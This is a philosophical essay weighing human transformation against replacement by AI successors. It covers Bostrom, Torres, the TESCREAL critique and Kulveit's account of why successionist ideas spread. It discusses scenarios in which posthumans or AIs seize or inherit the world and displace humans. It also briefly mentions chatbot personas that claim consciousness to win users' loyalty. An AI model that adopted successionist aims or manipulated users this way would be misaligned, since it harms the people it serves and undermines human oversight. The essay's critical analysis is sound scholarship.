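Sam Altman wants humans to merge with AI partly for defensive reasons. In his 2017 post "The Merge", he argues that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant. He would rather have "one team" whose members all care about one another, according to Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*. A year earlier, he told The New Yorker that without a merge, either we would enslave the AI or it would enslave us.

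But humans often fight one another even though they belong to the same species. In Altman's example, conflict arises because both sides want to dominate, so people could also avoid it by building AI that doesn't want to. Merging might not help much, because a person with electrodes in her brain could still be far slower than a machine alone. Altman also uses "merge" for anything from uploading to becoming close friends with a chatbot, and such a friendship would not transform anybody. According to The Nation, he wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that augment people, "not entities to replace them".

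In passages from *The Precipice* (2020) that Truthdig quotes, Toby Ord writes that reaching our full potential would probably mean changing into something beyond present-day humanity, and that "forever preserving humanity as it now is may also squander our legacy". But he thinks humanity should first make itself safe, and then reflect for a long time before it does anything irreversible.

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) gives the fullest argument. It defines a posthuman as a being with at least one posthuman capacity, meaning a general central capacity "greatly exceeding the maximum attainable by any current human being" without new technology. It lists three such capacities: healthspan, the ability to stay healthy and active; cognition, which includes memory, reasoning and the appreciation of things like music and humour; and emotion, the ability to enjoy life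 and respond fittingly to other people. Someone who stayed fit for 500 years with an ordinary mind would therefore count as posthuman.

Bostrom's first claim is that some posthuman lives would be very good, and part of his evidence is that people already want more of these capacities. In one survey he cites, only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or longer, yet 64% thought it would be worth doing so even if it took a strict diet, regular exercise and no smoking, alcohol or stress. He also compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley, until a sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, forests and a sea. It would be odd to assume that everything worth having is in the valley. But a territory that large could also hold great dangers, so the comparison supports sending out explorers more than it supports moving the whole tribe.

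His second claim is that becoming posthuman could be good *for us*, which does not follow from the first. Suppose the composer Joseph Haydn had a better life than an ordinary man called Joe Bloggs. Bloggs would still have little reason to want to turn into Haydn, because he would lose his memories, aims and personality, and somebody else would get the better life.

Bostrom therefore lists conditions under which a person would most plausibly survive becoming posthuman. She should gain new abilities while still being able to use her old ones. The change should be gradual, and she should choose each step. She should keep her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships, and the process should make sense as part of her life story. Bostrom warns against holding technological changes to a stricter standard than other changes. An adult has very little in common with the baby she once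 was, yet nobody thinks growing up was a misfortune for her.

However, a baby has few plans or friendships to lose. In Bostrom's sketch of the early stages of becoming posthuman, someone gives up weekends in the pub with old friends and finds new ones who care about weightier things than football. That may be an improvement, but it is hard to keep many relationships when only one person in each is changing. Bostrom grants that becoming posthuman could be bad for a man whose deepest commitment is to his wife, if she badly wants him to stay as he is, but he treats this as a special case. Such cases might be common if people changed at very different speeds.

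If the second claim is right, transformation has an advantage over Derek Shiller's proposal. On a strict person-affecting view, the happiness of artificial beings gives us no reason to create them, because they don't exist yet. But people who are already alive could gain a lot from transformation if it let them live to 170 in excellent health.

### Kass, Habermas, Fukuyama and the proposed treaty

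The older objections to transformation come from bioethics. Bostrom (2005), in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*, sorts them into the fear that becoming posthuman would degrade us and the fear that posthumans would threaten everyone else.

The American bioethicist Leon Kass expresses the first fear, that trying to turn a man into more than a man might dehumanise him, as turning him into a cockroach would. He expects mastery over human nature to end in something like Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom replies that nature's gifts include malaria and dementia, and that Huxley's characters are not posthuman, since their rulers have deliberately stunted them. He thinks real posthumans might surpass us in dignity, meaning moral excellence. Bostrom develops this idea elsewhere, drawing on the philosopher Aurel Kolnai, but The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects that he ignores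 passages in which Kolnai warns against just such a world.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), objects to parents choosing their children's genes. A daughter can argue with her upbringing and later reject it, but she can't argue with a choice her parents made about her genes before she was born, and she could never make such a choice for them. Habermas fears that knowing this might "undermine the essentially symmetrical relations between free and equal human beings".

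Bostrom answers that a child whose genes were chosen would have as much choice about her life as if chance had picked them. She might have more, since health and intelligence usually give people more options. He adds that in the 1970s people predicted severe psychological harm to children conceived by in vitro fertilisation, and that they were entirely wrong.

This deals with how many options the daughter has, but Habermas also worried about who chose them. Genes inherited by chance aren't part of anyone's plan for her, but parents might pick genes for musical talent because they want a violinist, and she might then feel their disappointment whenever she didn't play. The objection is weaker against a gene for a healthy heart, which is useful whatever she decides to do. Habermas accepts changes that prevent serious disease, because we can presume that the child would agree to them.

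His objection is also stronger against replacement than against transformation. Parents who edit a few genes leave most of their child's traits to chance, whereas a company that builds an AI may choose its abilities, its character and even its desires. Bostrom answers a similar objection from the philosopher Hans Jonas by saying that descendants who disliked our choices would be advanced enough to undo them. But a being whose makers had chosen its desires might never want to undo their choices.

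In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Francis Fukuyama worries that changing human nature would put equal rights at risk. He thinks people have these rights because they all share some essential human quality, which he calls Factor X. Bostrom says this treats moral recognition as if its supply were fixed. Western societies have extended full moral status to men without property, women and non-white people without taking it away from anyone else, and he thinks they could extend it to posthumans too.

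In those cases, though, the newcomers were as capable as the people who had kept them out. Posthumans would be more capable than us, so the danger is that they would claim a rank above ours. In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that anyone who can respond to moral reasons has passed the threshold for moral status, and that being better at it earns no extra status. Similarly, a professor of constitutional law gets one vote, like any other voter. Buchanan still sees a risk that enhanced people would restrict everyone else's rights, much as adults restrict children's rights even though nobody doubts children's moral status.

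A posthuman could ask why the threshold happens to be one that nearly all human adults can reach, and propose a higher one. To be convincing, the posthuman would have to name an ability that we lack and explain why it makes a being's interests count for more. It isn't obvious what that ability could be, but we may be unable to conceive of it, just as a mouse can't conceive of ours.

George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi (2002) proposed an international treaty against human cloning and inheritable genetic alteration, and wanted the law to treat both as crimes against humanity. They predicted that posthumans would see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people might kill the posthumans first if they could. Bostrom replies that every society contains groups that could destroy or enslave others, as the tallest 90% of people could enslave the shortest 10%,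 but that laws and institutions hold them back. He also doubts that there would be two separate species, and expects a continuum of people with different enhancements.

The height example makes the problem look easier than it is, because the shortest tenth could fight back effectively. We can learn little from it about people who could not. Bostrom accepts that a being able to take over the planet is a different matter, and says that whoever creates one has a duty to make sure it is humane.

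The treaty would ban the slow enhancement of scenario A but leave companies free to build AIs that might inherit the world peacefully, as in C, or seize it, as in D.

### A hundred generations

Suppose a woman called Ada is alive today, and each of her descendants shares 97% of their parent's abilities, bodily needs, tastes and moral beliefs. Ada's son never gets heart disease. His daughter needs only four hours of sleep. Later generations stop feeling envy, and later still the family replaces parts of the brain with something faster. No parent finds their child very strange. But 0.97 multiplied by itself a hundred times is about 0.05, so the hundredth descendant, born some 3,000 years from now, has only 5% in common with Ada.

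Suppose that a company builds an AI this year that also has 5% in common with Ada, and that it inherits the Earth when the last humans die of old age. Ada would find the two heirs equally alien. If she is glad about the first and horrified by the second, she must be reacting to how they came about.

She might say that her own line changed in small steps, but the company's AIs could too. The company could start with an AI that closely imitates Ada, including her memories, and release a hundred versions, each 97% like the last. The table compares this series with the other cases and adds one in which Ada lives for thousands of years and changes gradually.

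| | Small steps | Consent | Memory of Ada's life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada changes herself | Yes | She agrees to each step | Can last |
| Ada's line of descent | Yes | Parents agree; children can't | Ends with her, apart from stories and records |
| A series of AIs that begins with an imitation of Ada | Yes | Ada can agree to the first; each version might agree to the next | Can last, at least as information |
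| An AI built from scratch | No | Everyone then alive may agree; the AI can't | Only what it learns from records |

None of these features separates Ada's line from both kinds of AI. Her descendants can't consent to what their parents do, but no child consents to being born either, and in peaceful inheritance everyone alive agrees. Less memory is passed down Ada's line than through the series of AIs. Bostrom's conditions require memories, friendships and a continuous life story, which only a single long life can provide. These conditions help show that Ada might do well to become posthuman herself, but they have no bearing on whether her descendants should.

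Small steps are still useful because they give people time to notice mistakes. Each generation of Ada's family has about thirty years to see how the last change turned out. If the company released its hundred versions over ten years, it would have about five weeks for each.

That safeguard works only while people can still recognise a mistake. If each generation cared slightly less about music than the one before, nobody would miss much, and after a hundred generations there might be no music. Each generation also judges by slightly different standards from the last. Nina Panickssery accepts a posthuman line provided that each generation approves of how its children differ. But every generation could approve of its children even if the first would have been appalled by the last.

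In The Nation, Torres distinguishes technologies that improve the human condition from those that would replace it with a posthuman one. Pacemakers clearly belong to the first group and uploading to the second. No single step in Ada's line takes the family from the human condition to a posthuman one. The distinction can still be real, just as day differs from night even though one fades gradually into the other, but no generation would know that it should be the one to stop.

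The advantage of the line of descent is that nobody in it gives anything up. Everyone who wants children has them, loves them and sees them do well, whereas in peaceful inheritance the last people have no grandchildren. The two routes therefore differ greatly in what the people living through them lose, even if they lead to equally alien heirs. Someone who cares only about who is alive in 3,000 years has no reason to prefer Ada's line, but few people care only about that.

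### Unaltered descendants change too

Ada might insist that her heirs share her values, but even unaltered descendants would come to hold different ones. Bostrom remarks that a hunter-gatherer might already think us posthuman because of our cities, supermarkets and knowledge of the stars. His examples concern abilities and ways of life, but values can change faster. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who approved of marriage between black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021, about two generations later, without any genetic engineering.

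We should therefore compare altered descendants with unaltered ones rather than with Ada. Suppose each unaltered generation keeps 99% of what its parents had in common with Ada. After a hundred generations, unaltered descendants would have about 37% in common with Ada, against 5% for the altered line. The percentages are invented, but even people who ban all enhancement will not get heirs who think as they do. Robin Hanson uses this drift to argue that we may as well be partial to machines.

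His conclusion follows only if the drift has no limits, and so far it seems to have had limits. In *Gilgamesh*, parts of which are nearly four thousand years old, a king mourns a dead friend and becomes terrified of dying himself. We still understand him, though beliefs about gods, kings and slaves have changed over the some 130 generations since. People in all those generations needed food, depended on their parents and lost people they loved. If this shared nature limits how far values drift, unaltered descendants might never share much less than, say, half of Ada's values, while altered ones could.

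On this account, some enhancements are riskier than others. Removing the capacity for grief would remove one of the limits. A longer healthspan might actually slow the drift. If people lived for 500 years and had children only towards the end, 3,000 years would contain six generations instead of a hundred, and at 97% each the last would still have 83% in common with Ada. (This assumes that people don't change their own minds much over 500 years, which may be too pessimistic about them, or too optimistic.)

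Ada may also care about why values change. Attitudes to marriage changed partly because people listened to arguments and got to know one another, and we can be glad of that even when it means we disagree with our great-grandparents. Parents who change their children's desires by editing genes do so without persuading anyone. So she could reasonably accept heirs who disagree with her for reasons she might have come to accept, but object if somebody had engineered them to disagree. The same standard would apply to AIs, and some might meet it.

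### Would posthumans keep us?

People outside Ada's family may refuse to change. Tech Policy Press' *digital eugenics and the extinction of humanity* recounts that in 2025 the columnist Ross Douthat asked the investor Peter Thiel whether the human race should endure, and Thiel hesitated. The question is awkward for anyone who hopes for radical transformation, because "the human race" could mean the changed people or those who stay as they are.

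Torres thinks that the second group would not last. The fullest statement of the argument is in *A Pro-Human Manifesto, Part 1*, and the essay on AI successionism contains a shorter one. It describes an agenda with two steps. People first create posthumans or become them, and the posthumans then replace humanity. Supporters of the coexistence view accept the first step and reject the second. Torres thinks they can't have one without the other, for roughly these reasons:

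1. Posthumans would run technology, science, the economy and politics, since that is the point of creating them.
2. Unenhanced humans would then be useless to them.
3. Humans would also be costly, because they would go on using finite resources that posthumans could use for their own purposes.
4. The powerful do not keep others around who are useless and in the way.
5. So *Homo sapiens* would not survive for more than a brief moment after posthumans arrived.

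Torres adds that some people think there are ethical reasons to remove us, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky wondering whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around.

In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from his 2026 book, Gregory Stock argues that a superintelligence would have no need to get rid of humanity because we are so useful to it. This is plausible while machines need people to build power stations and repair cables, but Torres has in mind a later time, when they would not. In any case, a species that survives only as long as it is useful has little security.

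The further posthumans have spread, the less they would give up by keeping humans. If they could collect even a small part of the Sun's power in space, our share would be too small to be worth fighting over. The danger to us would therefore be greatest early on, while they were still confined to the Earth and we were in the way, since farming takes up nearly half of the planet's habitable land.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. Working people support the very old and the severely disabled at considerable expense. The Indian government forbids anyone to approach North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants hunt and gather, produce nothing India needs and want to be left alone. Property also protects people who do no work. A pensioner still gets dividends from her shares in a company that no longer needs her work, and humans who owned part of a posthuman economy could live on dividends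 too.

The history of horses is less encouraging. The United States had more than twenty million horses and mules in 1915, when they pulled ploughs and wagons, but only about three million in 1960. They had become useless and costly, though people kept some because they liked them. According to Truthdig, some transhumanists already speak of "legacy humans", whom posthumans might keep in pens or as pets. Supporters of coexistence hope for much more than survival on those terms.

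Humans, unlike horses, can own things and go to court, but that helps only as long as the stronger side respects the courts. The United States signed hundreds of treaties with Native American nations and broke many of them when settlers wanted the land. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume argued that if rational creatures too weak ever to resist us lived among us, we should treat them gently, but we would owe them no justice and they could own no property. Most people today would reject this because they think the weak need rights more than anyone else. Posthumans might reject it too, or they might agree with Hume.

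Workers pay for pensions partly because they expect to grow old themselves, and people support those with disabilities partly because they could become disabled too. Posthumans would also lack this reason to treat unenhanced humans decently, since none of them would expect to become one.

Transformation would protect people who refuse enhancement better than replacement would, at least for the first few generations. The first posthumans to come about by transformation would have unenhanced parents, brothers and friends. If Bostrom is right about a continuum, there would also be many partly enhanced people, who would have a selfish reason to defend the least enhanced, since a rule that let the most enhanced remove them would soon apply to people in the middle too. Newly built AIs would have no human relatives, and there might be nobody between them and humans. Later, the family ties created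 by transformation would fade, and the middle might disappear if everyone in it upgraded to keep up with the most enhanced.

We could survive for more than a brief moment even if laws and affection eventually failed to protect us, but they would have to last a very long time to make coexistence permanent. Even with only a 1% chance of failing each century, they would be more likely than not to fail within 7,000 years. Posthumans who thought a thousand times faster than we do would fit 100,000 years' worth of politics into each of those centuries. So Torres seems right that coexistence would be fragile, but has not shown that it would be short.

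*Homo sapiens* could also dwindle without anyone breaking a law. Suppose one unenhanced family in ten enhances its children in each generation, and the rest have just enough children to replace themselves. Starting from 8 billion, about 200,000 unenhanced people would remain after a hundred generations. But groups that refuse a technology don't always shrink. The Amish, who avoid much modern technology, have large families and now number about 400,000, roughly twice as many as twenty years ago.

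In Torres's broad sense, even a voluntary decline would be replacement. If the parents had chosen freely, it would be hard to say who was wronged. But their choice might not be free if employers no longer hired unenhanced workers or schools taught too fast for unenhanced children. The Nation quotes Ray Kurzweil as saying that people who choose not to upgrade "won't be around for very long to influence the debate". A choice made under that threat is closer to surrender than consent, so coexistence requires that people who stay unenhanced can still earn or own enough to live well.

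Torres also expects trouble before posthumans have any power, arguing that almost none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital posthumans to take over and that those who do have not worked out how the transition would happen. Torres cites no survey of what people want. The claim is plausible for uploading and rule by machines, but much less plausible for a longer healthy life, the first of Bostrom's posthuman capacities. Most people would probably accept an offer to stay healthy until 170, and by Bostrom's definition that would already make them posthuman.

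## Is the wish for successors an ideology, and are its critics fair?

Torres's doubts about coexistence are part of a wider criticism of people who hope for posthuman successors. Critics say these people mislead the public about what they want, got their goals from eugenicists and theologians, and believe in successors because the belief comforts them. Together, these criticisms amount to calling the wish for successors an ideology, meaning a set of ideas that people hold because it meets a need, whether or not it is true.

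### Do opponents of extinction mean what the public means?

In Truthdig, Torres cites a 2017 survey in which roughly 40% of Americans saw at least a 50% chance that global warming will drive humans extinct. In a later survey, 55% were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. Presumably most respondents had *Homo sapiens* in mind. Bostrom and Ord also want to prevent human extinction, but they define humanity so broadly that they could consider this goal met even if no *Homo sapiens* were left. Torres thinks this has confused the whole public discussion.

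Logicians call it equivocation when an argument works only because a word changes its meaning partway through. The argument that Torres fears people will accept concerns longtermists, who think that improving the very distant future is one of the most important things anyone can do:

1. Most people want to prevent human extinction.
2. Longtermists want to prevent human extinction.
3. So longtermists want what most people want.

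The conclusion does not follow if "human" means *Homo sapiens* in the first line and includes posthumans in the second.

The ambiguity makes no difference to plans for preventing an asteroid strike or a pandemic, because one that killed everyone would end humanity on either meaning. It makes a great difference with AI. A company could promise that its machines will never cause human extinction and keep that promise, in the wide sense, even if conscious machines replaced every person on Earth.

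Bostrom and Ord can reply that they print their definitions, and that the narrow meaning of "extinction" has an odd result. If our descendants slowly evolved into another species over a million years, and nobody died early, this would count as extinction, just as a nuclear war that killed everyone would. Yet hardly anybody mourns the earlier species that turned into ours. This is a good defence of their books, but a weaker one of slogans and interviews, where nobody gives a definition. Longtermists could easily say "extinction without successors" when that is what they mean.

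Torres also uses "extinctionist" too broadly. Elon Musk counts himself among the "humanists", but Torres replies that Musk's brain-implant company, Neuralink, is extinctionist in an "obvious and undeniable sense", because merging brains with AI moves us towards a future that posthumans will dominate. In January 2024, Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, received an implant that lets him move a cursor and play chess by thinking. For implants to end the species, they would have to turn people into posthumans, who would then have to displace everyone else. Musk might want the first and dread the second. Torres may be right that the first would lead to the second, but failing to foresee a result is different from favouring it.

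The label "pro-extinctionist" also covers both people who want extinction to be voluntary and people who would accept force. That difference matters to Torres, who thinks, with some qualifications, that extinction is bad only because of how it happens. In the Truthdig article, Torres contrasts pessimists and environmentalists, most of whom insist that extinction be voluntary, with accelerationists, whose view is compatible with a violent takeover. This description of accelerationists is fair to Nick Land, but Derek Shiller rules out force, and so does Richard Sutton when he says that change should be voluntary. By Torres's ethics, what Shiller recommends might not be bad.

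### The TESCREAL bundle

In 2023, Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, coined the name TESCREAL for the movement they see behind these hopes. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism, according to *TESCREAL*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded.

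| Ideology | Main idea | Does it require posthuman successors? |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to surpass their biological limits | Most supporters hope for them |
| Extropianism | People should settle space and create or become many kinds of posthuman minds | Yes |
| Singularitarianism | Machine intelligence will soon transform the world, and people should try to make this go well | No |
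| Cosmism | Minds should spread through the universe, merging with technology as they go | Usually |
| Rationalism | People should learn to reason better, for instance by using probabilities and correcting known biases | No |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as they can | No |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a moral priority | Only if posthumans would make it better |

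In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (First Monday, 2024), Gebru and Torres argue that much of the drive to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task that people can, comes from values rooted in the "Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". They say that racism, classism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists remain widespread among people who want AGI. In their view, this leads to systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while developers avoid accountability by talking about safety.

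The seven groups do share people and institutions. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and the institute he later ran at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2023, Sam Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known rationalist, with getting many people interested in AGI and helping DeepMind raise its early funding.

But some of these people now want opposite things. Yudkowsky calls for a worldwide halt to developing superintelligence, while Guillaume Verdon wants to reach it as fast as possible. Many effective altruists have no interest in either aim and donate to buy malaria nets. Ozy Brennan, in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who are sympathetic to transhumanism, complained in 2023 that the acronym works like a conspiracy theory and leaves out a long tradition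 of left-wing futurism.

A survey could help settle whether the seven ideas form a bundle. If 80% of the people in these circles held each idea, and holding one didn't make a person more likely to hold another, only about 21% would hold all seven (0.8 to the seventh power). If the same 80% held all seven, "bundle" would be a good description. Until someone finds out, a critic can't infer that a person wants posthumans because she calls herself an effective altruist.

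Globaia, an educational organisation that summarised the paper, adds that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to the ideologies. It explains that the paper's claim is about the ideologies that drive the race to build AGI. This is a reasonable answer, because an engineer can work for a company without sharing the beliefs that led its founders to start it. It also narrows the thesis to founders and funders, who have plenty of other motives, such as money.

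Torres now says that "TESCREAL" means the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley, and that a TESCREAList is anyone who accepts it. On this definition, effective altruists who reject the worldview are no longer counterexamples. But the acronym is then misleading, since people can belong to several of the seven groups it lists without being TESCREALists. Torres also expects more public disputes among TESCREALists over which kind of successor is best. A single movement can contain such disputes, as Christianity contains both Protestants and Catholics, but critics who treat everyone in it as an ally of Sutton would make a mistake that Torres warns against.

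### How much does the link with eugenics show?

The strongest historical evidence for the link is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. But in 1935 he had co-written *We Europeans*, which attacked Nazi race theories. He also described transhumanism as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", which is not a wish for successors.

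A historical link to eugenics proves little by itself. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and nobody thinks a medical trial is suspect because it uses correlation. The link would matter if people who want posthumans still relied on the ideas that made eugenics wrong.

Eugenicists ranked people by worth and wanted the state to decide who should have children. Most transhumanists reject state control and want parents to choose, but they find it harder to distance themselves from the ranking. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, for example, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures among the possible dangers, because humanity might grow less intelligent if intelligent people had fewer children. He did not think this a serious risk, since genetic change is slow and technology would overtake it.

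Torres also reports that Yudkowsky compared keeping biological humans going in a posthuman world to deliberately having a disabled child. The comparison assumes that a disabled life is a worse one. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues in *The Minority Body* (2016) that physical disabilities are ways of being different, and that much of the harm they bring comes from how others treat disabled people. Her view is controversial, since many disabled people would gladly take a cure. But anyone who argues that posthumans should exist instead of us because they would have better lives needs to say what makes a life better, and people have often judged this badly for lives unlike their own.

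Gebru and Torres's criticism of ranking lives is therefore stronger than their argument from personal connections. Remarks by a few prominent people can't establish their claim that prejudice is widespread among those who want AGI. Their practical advice does not depend on the history. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can write safety rules for a program that reads X-rays but not for a machine that is supposed to do everything.

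### Is it a religion without God?

Sigal Samuel, in her Vox article on successionism, traces the hope for posthumans back through several Christian thinkers. In the *Oration on the Dignity of Man* (1486), the philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola has God tell Adam that he has no fixed nature and may sink to the level of the beasts or raise himself to the divine. In the twentieth century, the Jesuit priest and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin imagined human minds joining into a single layer of thought around the Earth, then rising towards an "Omega Point" that he identified with Christ. Huxley was Teilhard's friend and wrote the introduction to the English edition of his main book. Ray Kurzweil tells a similar story without Christ, in which intelligence spreads until even "dumb" matter wakes up. He calls this "the ultimate destiny of the universe", a phrase that an article in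 The Atlantic describes as odd for a professed scientific materialist.

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds the same pattern in Moravec's and Kurzweil's promises, which follow the order of events in Christian belief: technology will mend a broken world, extend the life of the mortal body and free the mind from matter.

Adam Kirsch, who wrote the Atlantic essay and the book *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), pairs transhumanists with what he calls Anthropocene antihumanists, people so appalled by the damage humans do to nature that they welcome our disappearance. He grants that the two groups have little in common. Transhumanists believe the universe would be meaningless without minds, while antihumanists believe it doesn't need them. But he thinks both appeal to people who trust science and still long for an absolute moral demand, and that both meet this longing by asking humanity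 to find meaning in giving up its own existence.

The political scientist Charles Rubin, who reviewed Kirsch's book for The New Atlantis in *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, says the pairing is not new. He had already compared the transhumanists' robots with the hopes of deep ecologists in *The Green Crusade* (1994). One of those ecologists suggested that Sasquatch, the legendary ape-man, might be an ideal for a more mature humanity. Rubin also thinks that self-sacrifice fits the transhumanists badly, because Kurzweil promises his readers immortality and sexual pleasures nobody has yet known.

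Rubin is right about transhumanists who expect to become posthuman themselves. Kirsch's description better fits Moravec, who hopes machines will take humanity's place, and Shiller, who asks the species to step aside. They agree with radical environmentalists that the world would be better without us, but the two groups want opposite things to come afterwards. Moravec expects machines to spread through space and turn all the matter they meet, living or dead, into computers, which should horrify anyone who wants people gone so that the forests can recover.

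Rubin mainly objects that Kirsch gives in at the end. Kirsch argues that humanists prize freedom and reason, so they can't defend humanity by setting an arbitrary limit to progress, which would be reactionary. Rubin answers that this assumes the people who want us gone stand for freedom and reason. He also thinks Kirsch makes too much of the fact that every species eventually dies out, since every person dies too and nobody thinks that justifies murder.

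### What can a family tree prove?

In 1931 the astronomer and Catholic priest Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe began as a single dense "primeval atom". Some scientists, including Fred Hoyle, suspected that the idea was Genesis in disguise. Most astronomers came to accept it in the 1960s, after the discovery of faint radiation left over from the early universe. The theory did resemble Genesis, but that had no bearing on whether it was true.

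Observation can't test the claim that machines ought to inherit the Earth, as it could test Lemaître's theory, so the claim's origins deserve more attention. History can show that somebody has kept a conclusion after giving up the premise that supported it. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1958 that talk of moral obligation had outlived the belief in a divine lawgiver that gave it sense, as if people still called each other criminals after abolishing the courts. Teilhard trusted the direction of the universe because he thought God was drawing it towards Himself. Sutton and Verdon trust that direction too, but their arguments don't include a God who guides it. We could have found this gap without reading Teilhard, but he makes it easier to see why people miss it.

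Secular defenders of humanity face the same awkward question, because they too have kept a religious conclusion and have to find another way to support it. John Locke held that people may not destroy one another because they are all God's workmanship, and much of what we believe about human dignity has a similar origin.

History can also affect how much weight to give to other people's opinions. When we hear that many clever people believe something, we usually take it as some evidence that they are right. How much evidence it is depends on whether they would have believed it anyway. In symbols,

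odds after = odds before × P(they believe it | it is right) / P(they believe it | it is wrong)

Suppose someone thinks the odds are 1 to 4 that machines ought to replace us, then learns that 30% of AI researchers think so. If good reasons would have persuaded 30% of them and wishful thinking alone would have persuaded 15%, the odds double to 1 to 2. If 30% would have believed it in either case, the odds stay at 1 to 4 rather than falling. So even a complete explanation of why people believe in succession leaves the arguments for it as strong as they were.

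### Why do successionist ideas spread?

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit offers an explanation of this kind in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He asks which ideas spread best from mind to mind. Ideas that relieve a conflict between two things a person already believes spread well.

Kulveit thinks people who build AI have several such conflicts. They know the argument that machines much more powerful than us would probably escape our control, yet they are working to make machines more powerful and think of themselves as good. They may also grieve at the thought that machines will outdo everything people are proud of, while two centuries of history have taught them that progress is usually good. To resolve all of this at once, they would have to believe that they are heroes, that they are on the right side of history, and that the future will be good. Successionism offers them all three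 beliefs. Kulveit admits that it is one of the less common answers, and that most people settle for "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" or "the risk is not that high".

He thinks nobody has to invent a new creed, because the ideas for one already exist. Some of them make humanity look worse, as when Daniel Faggella says that "dumb apes forever" would be a dumb ending for life on Earth. Others raise the standing of machines by borrowing the language of civil rights, or make succession look like destiny. Chatbots may now spread such ideas too. A chatbot persona that claims to be conscious can win the loyalty of users, who then repeat what it told them. The companies that make chatbots, however, have an interest in their seeming harmless and denying that they have feelings.

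Kulveit predicts from this account that successionism should be most common among the people closest to the development of AGI, because they should feel the most strain. That seems to be true, but another explanation is that people who already like the idea of artificial heirs go into AI. To tell the two apart, someone would have to ask researchers for their views before they joined an AI company and again some years later. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988, when robots could barely cross a room and few people worried about them, so he can't have been trying to ease guilt about imminent danger. Kulveit could reply that Moravec contributed one part of successionism and that the strain explains why people are adopting it now.

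Kulveit calls successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous" and tries to explain their spread without first showing that they are false. It is easy to explain an opponent's beliefs this way. Some sceptics say that people believe in the dangers of AI because it is exciting to be among the few who know a terrible secret, but neither explanation is evidence of how dangerous AI is.

He has a better criticism of how successionists argue. They often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then act as if they had defended the much bolder claim that whatever succession is likely to happen if nobody prevents it would be good. Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey. The criticism is fair when someone answers worries about today's race to build AI by saying that a wise civilisation might choose artificial heirs in ten thousand years.

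### Does the same account fit Team Human?

Siding with humanity can also be comforting. A translator who has lost work to a machine may feel useless, and Team Human offers her a cause she can belong to just by being human, and a role as someone who resists. Its view that what machines do doesn't really count eases her fear of being outdone. She can also see herself as being on the right side of a war for survival.

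Evolution gives us a deeper reason to be suspicious of our preference for human heirs. People who didn't care whether they had children tended to leave fewer of them, so most of us descend from people who did care. We would want human heirs even if there were nothing especially good about them. If this kind of origin discredited a belief, it would discredit the belief that humans are the best possible inhabitants of the future more than it would discredit successionism.

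Kulveit is open about wanting his own side to persuade people too. He asks for "smart, viable pro-human ideologies" and lists ideas that he thinks are both true and able to spread. He also warns against two popular defences of humanity. People who say that AI will never be able to do much will look foolish as it improves, and a flat denial that any AI could deserve moral consideration is unsound and will be hard to keep up once AIs argue their own case. Supporters of humanity can also switch between a modest claim and a much stronger one, saying that humans must rule forever but, when challenged, defending only the claim that nobody may replace people against their will.

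But Team Human is less exposed to this sort of criticism if it claims less. Evolution made me thirsty, but learning this gives me no reason to stop drinking. A woman who wants grandchildren is in the same position as long as she only says what she wants, which is about all Bernard Williams thought she needed to do. Sutton and Shiller, however, say that other people should accept artificial heirs, so they need reasons that would convince somebody who doesn't share their wish for them.

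### What do the critics offer instead?

Douglas Rushkoff's Team Human is mainly a programme for reforming today's economy, and its reforms would still be useful if he were wrong about machines. But it gives little help with scenario C, in which nobody is trying to get rid of humans. To address that scenario, we need to explain why humanity should go on.

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence", was signed on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*. In that earlier letter, Leo XIII defended the rights of workers against the factory owners of the industrial revolution. Leo XIV said in 2025 that he took his name partly because of it, and that he saw AI as another industrial revolution. The choice of anniversary links AI to the question of who owns the factories, which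 is closer to Rushkoff's concerns than to Moravec's.

Catholic teaching holds that every person has a dignity that comes from God, who made human beings in His image. *Dignitas infinita*, a 2024 Vatican declaration, says that nobody can lose this dignity, whatever their circumstances. If worth has nothing to do with ability, a machine can't deserve our place by being cleverer, any more than a clever person deserves the place of somebody with dementia. And if God willed that there should be human beings, it is not up to us to decide that there should be none. This would give humanity a duty to continue, which partiality could not.

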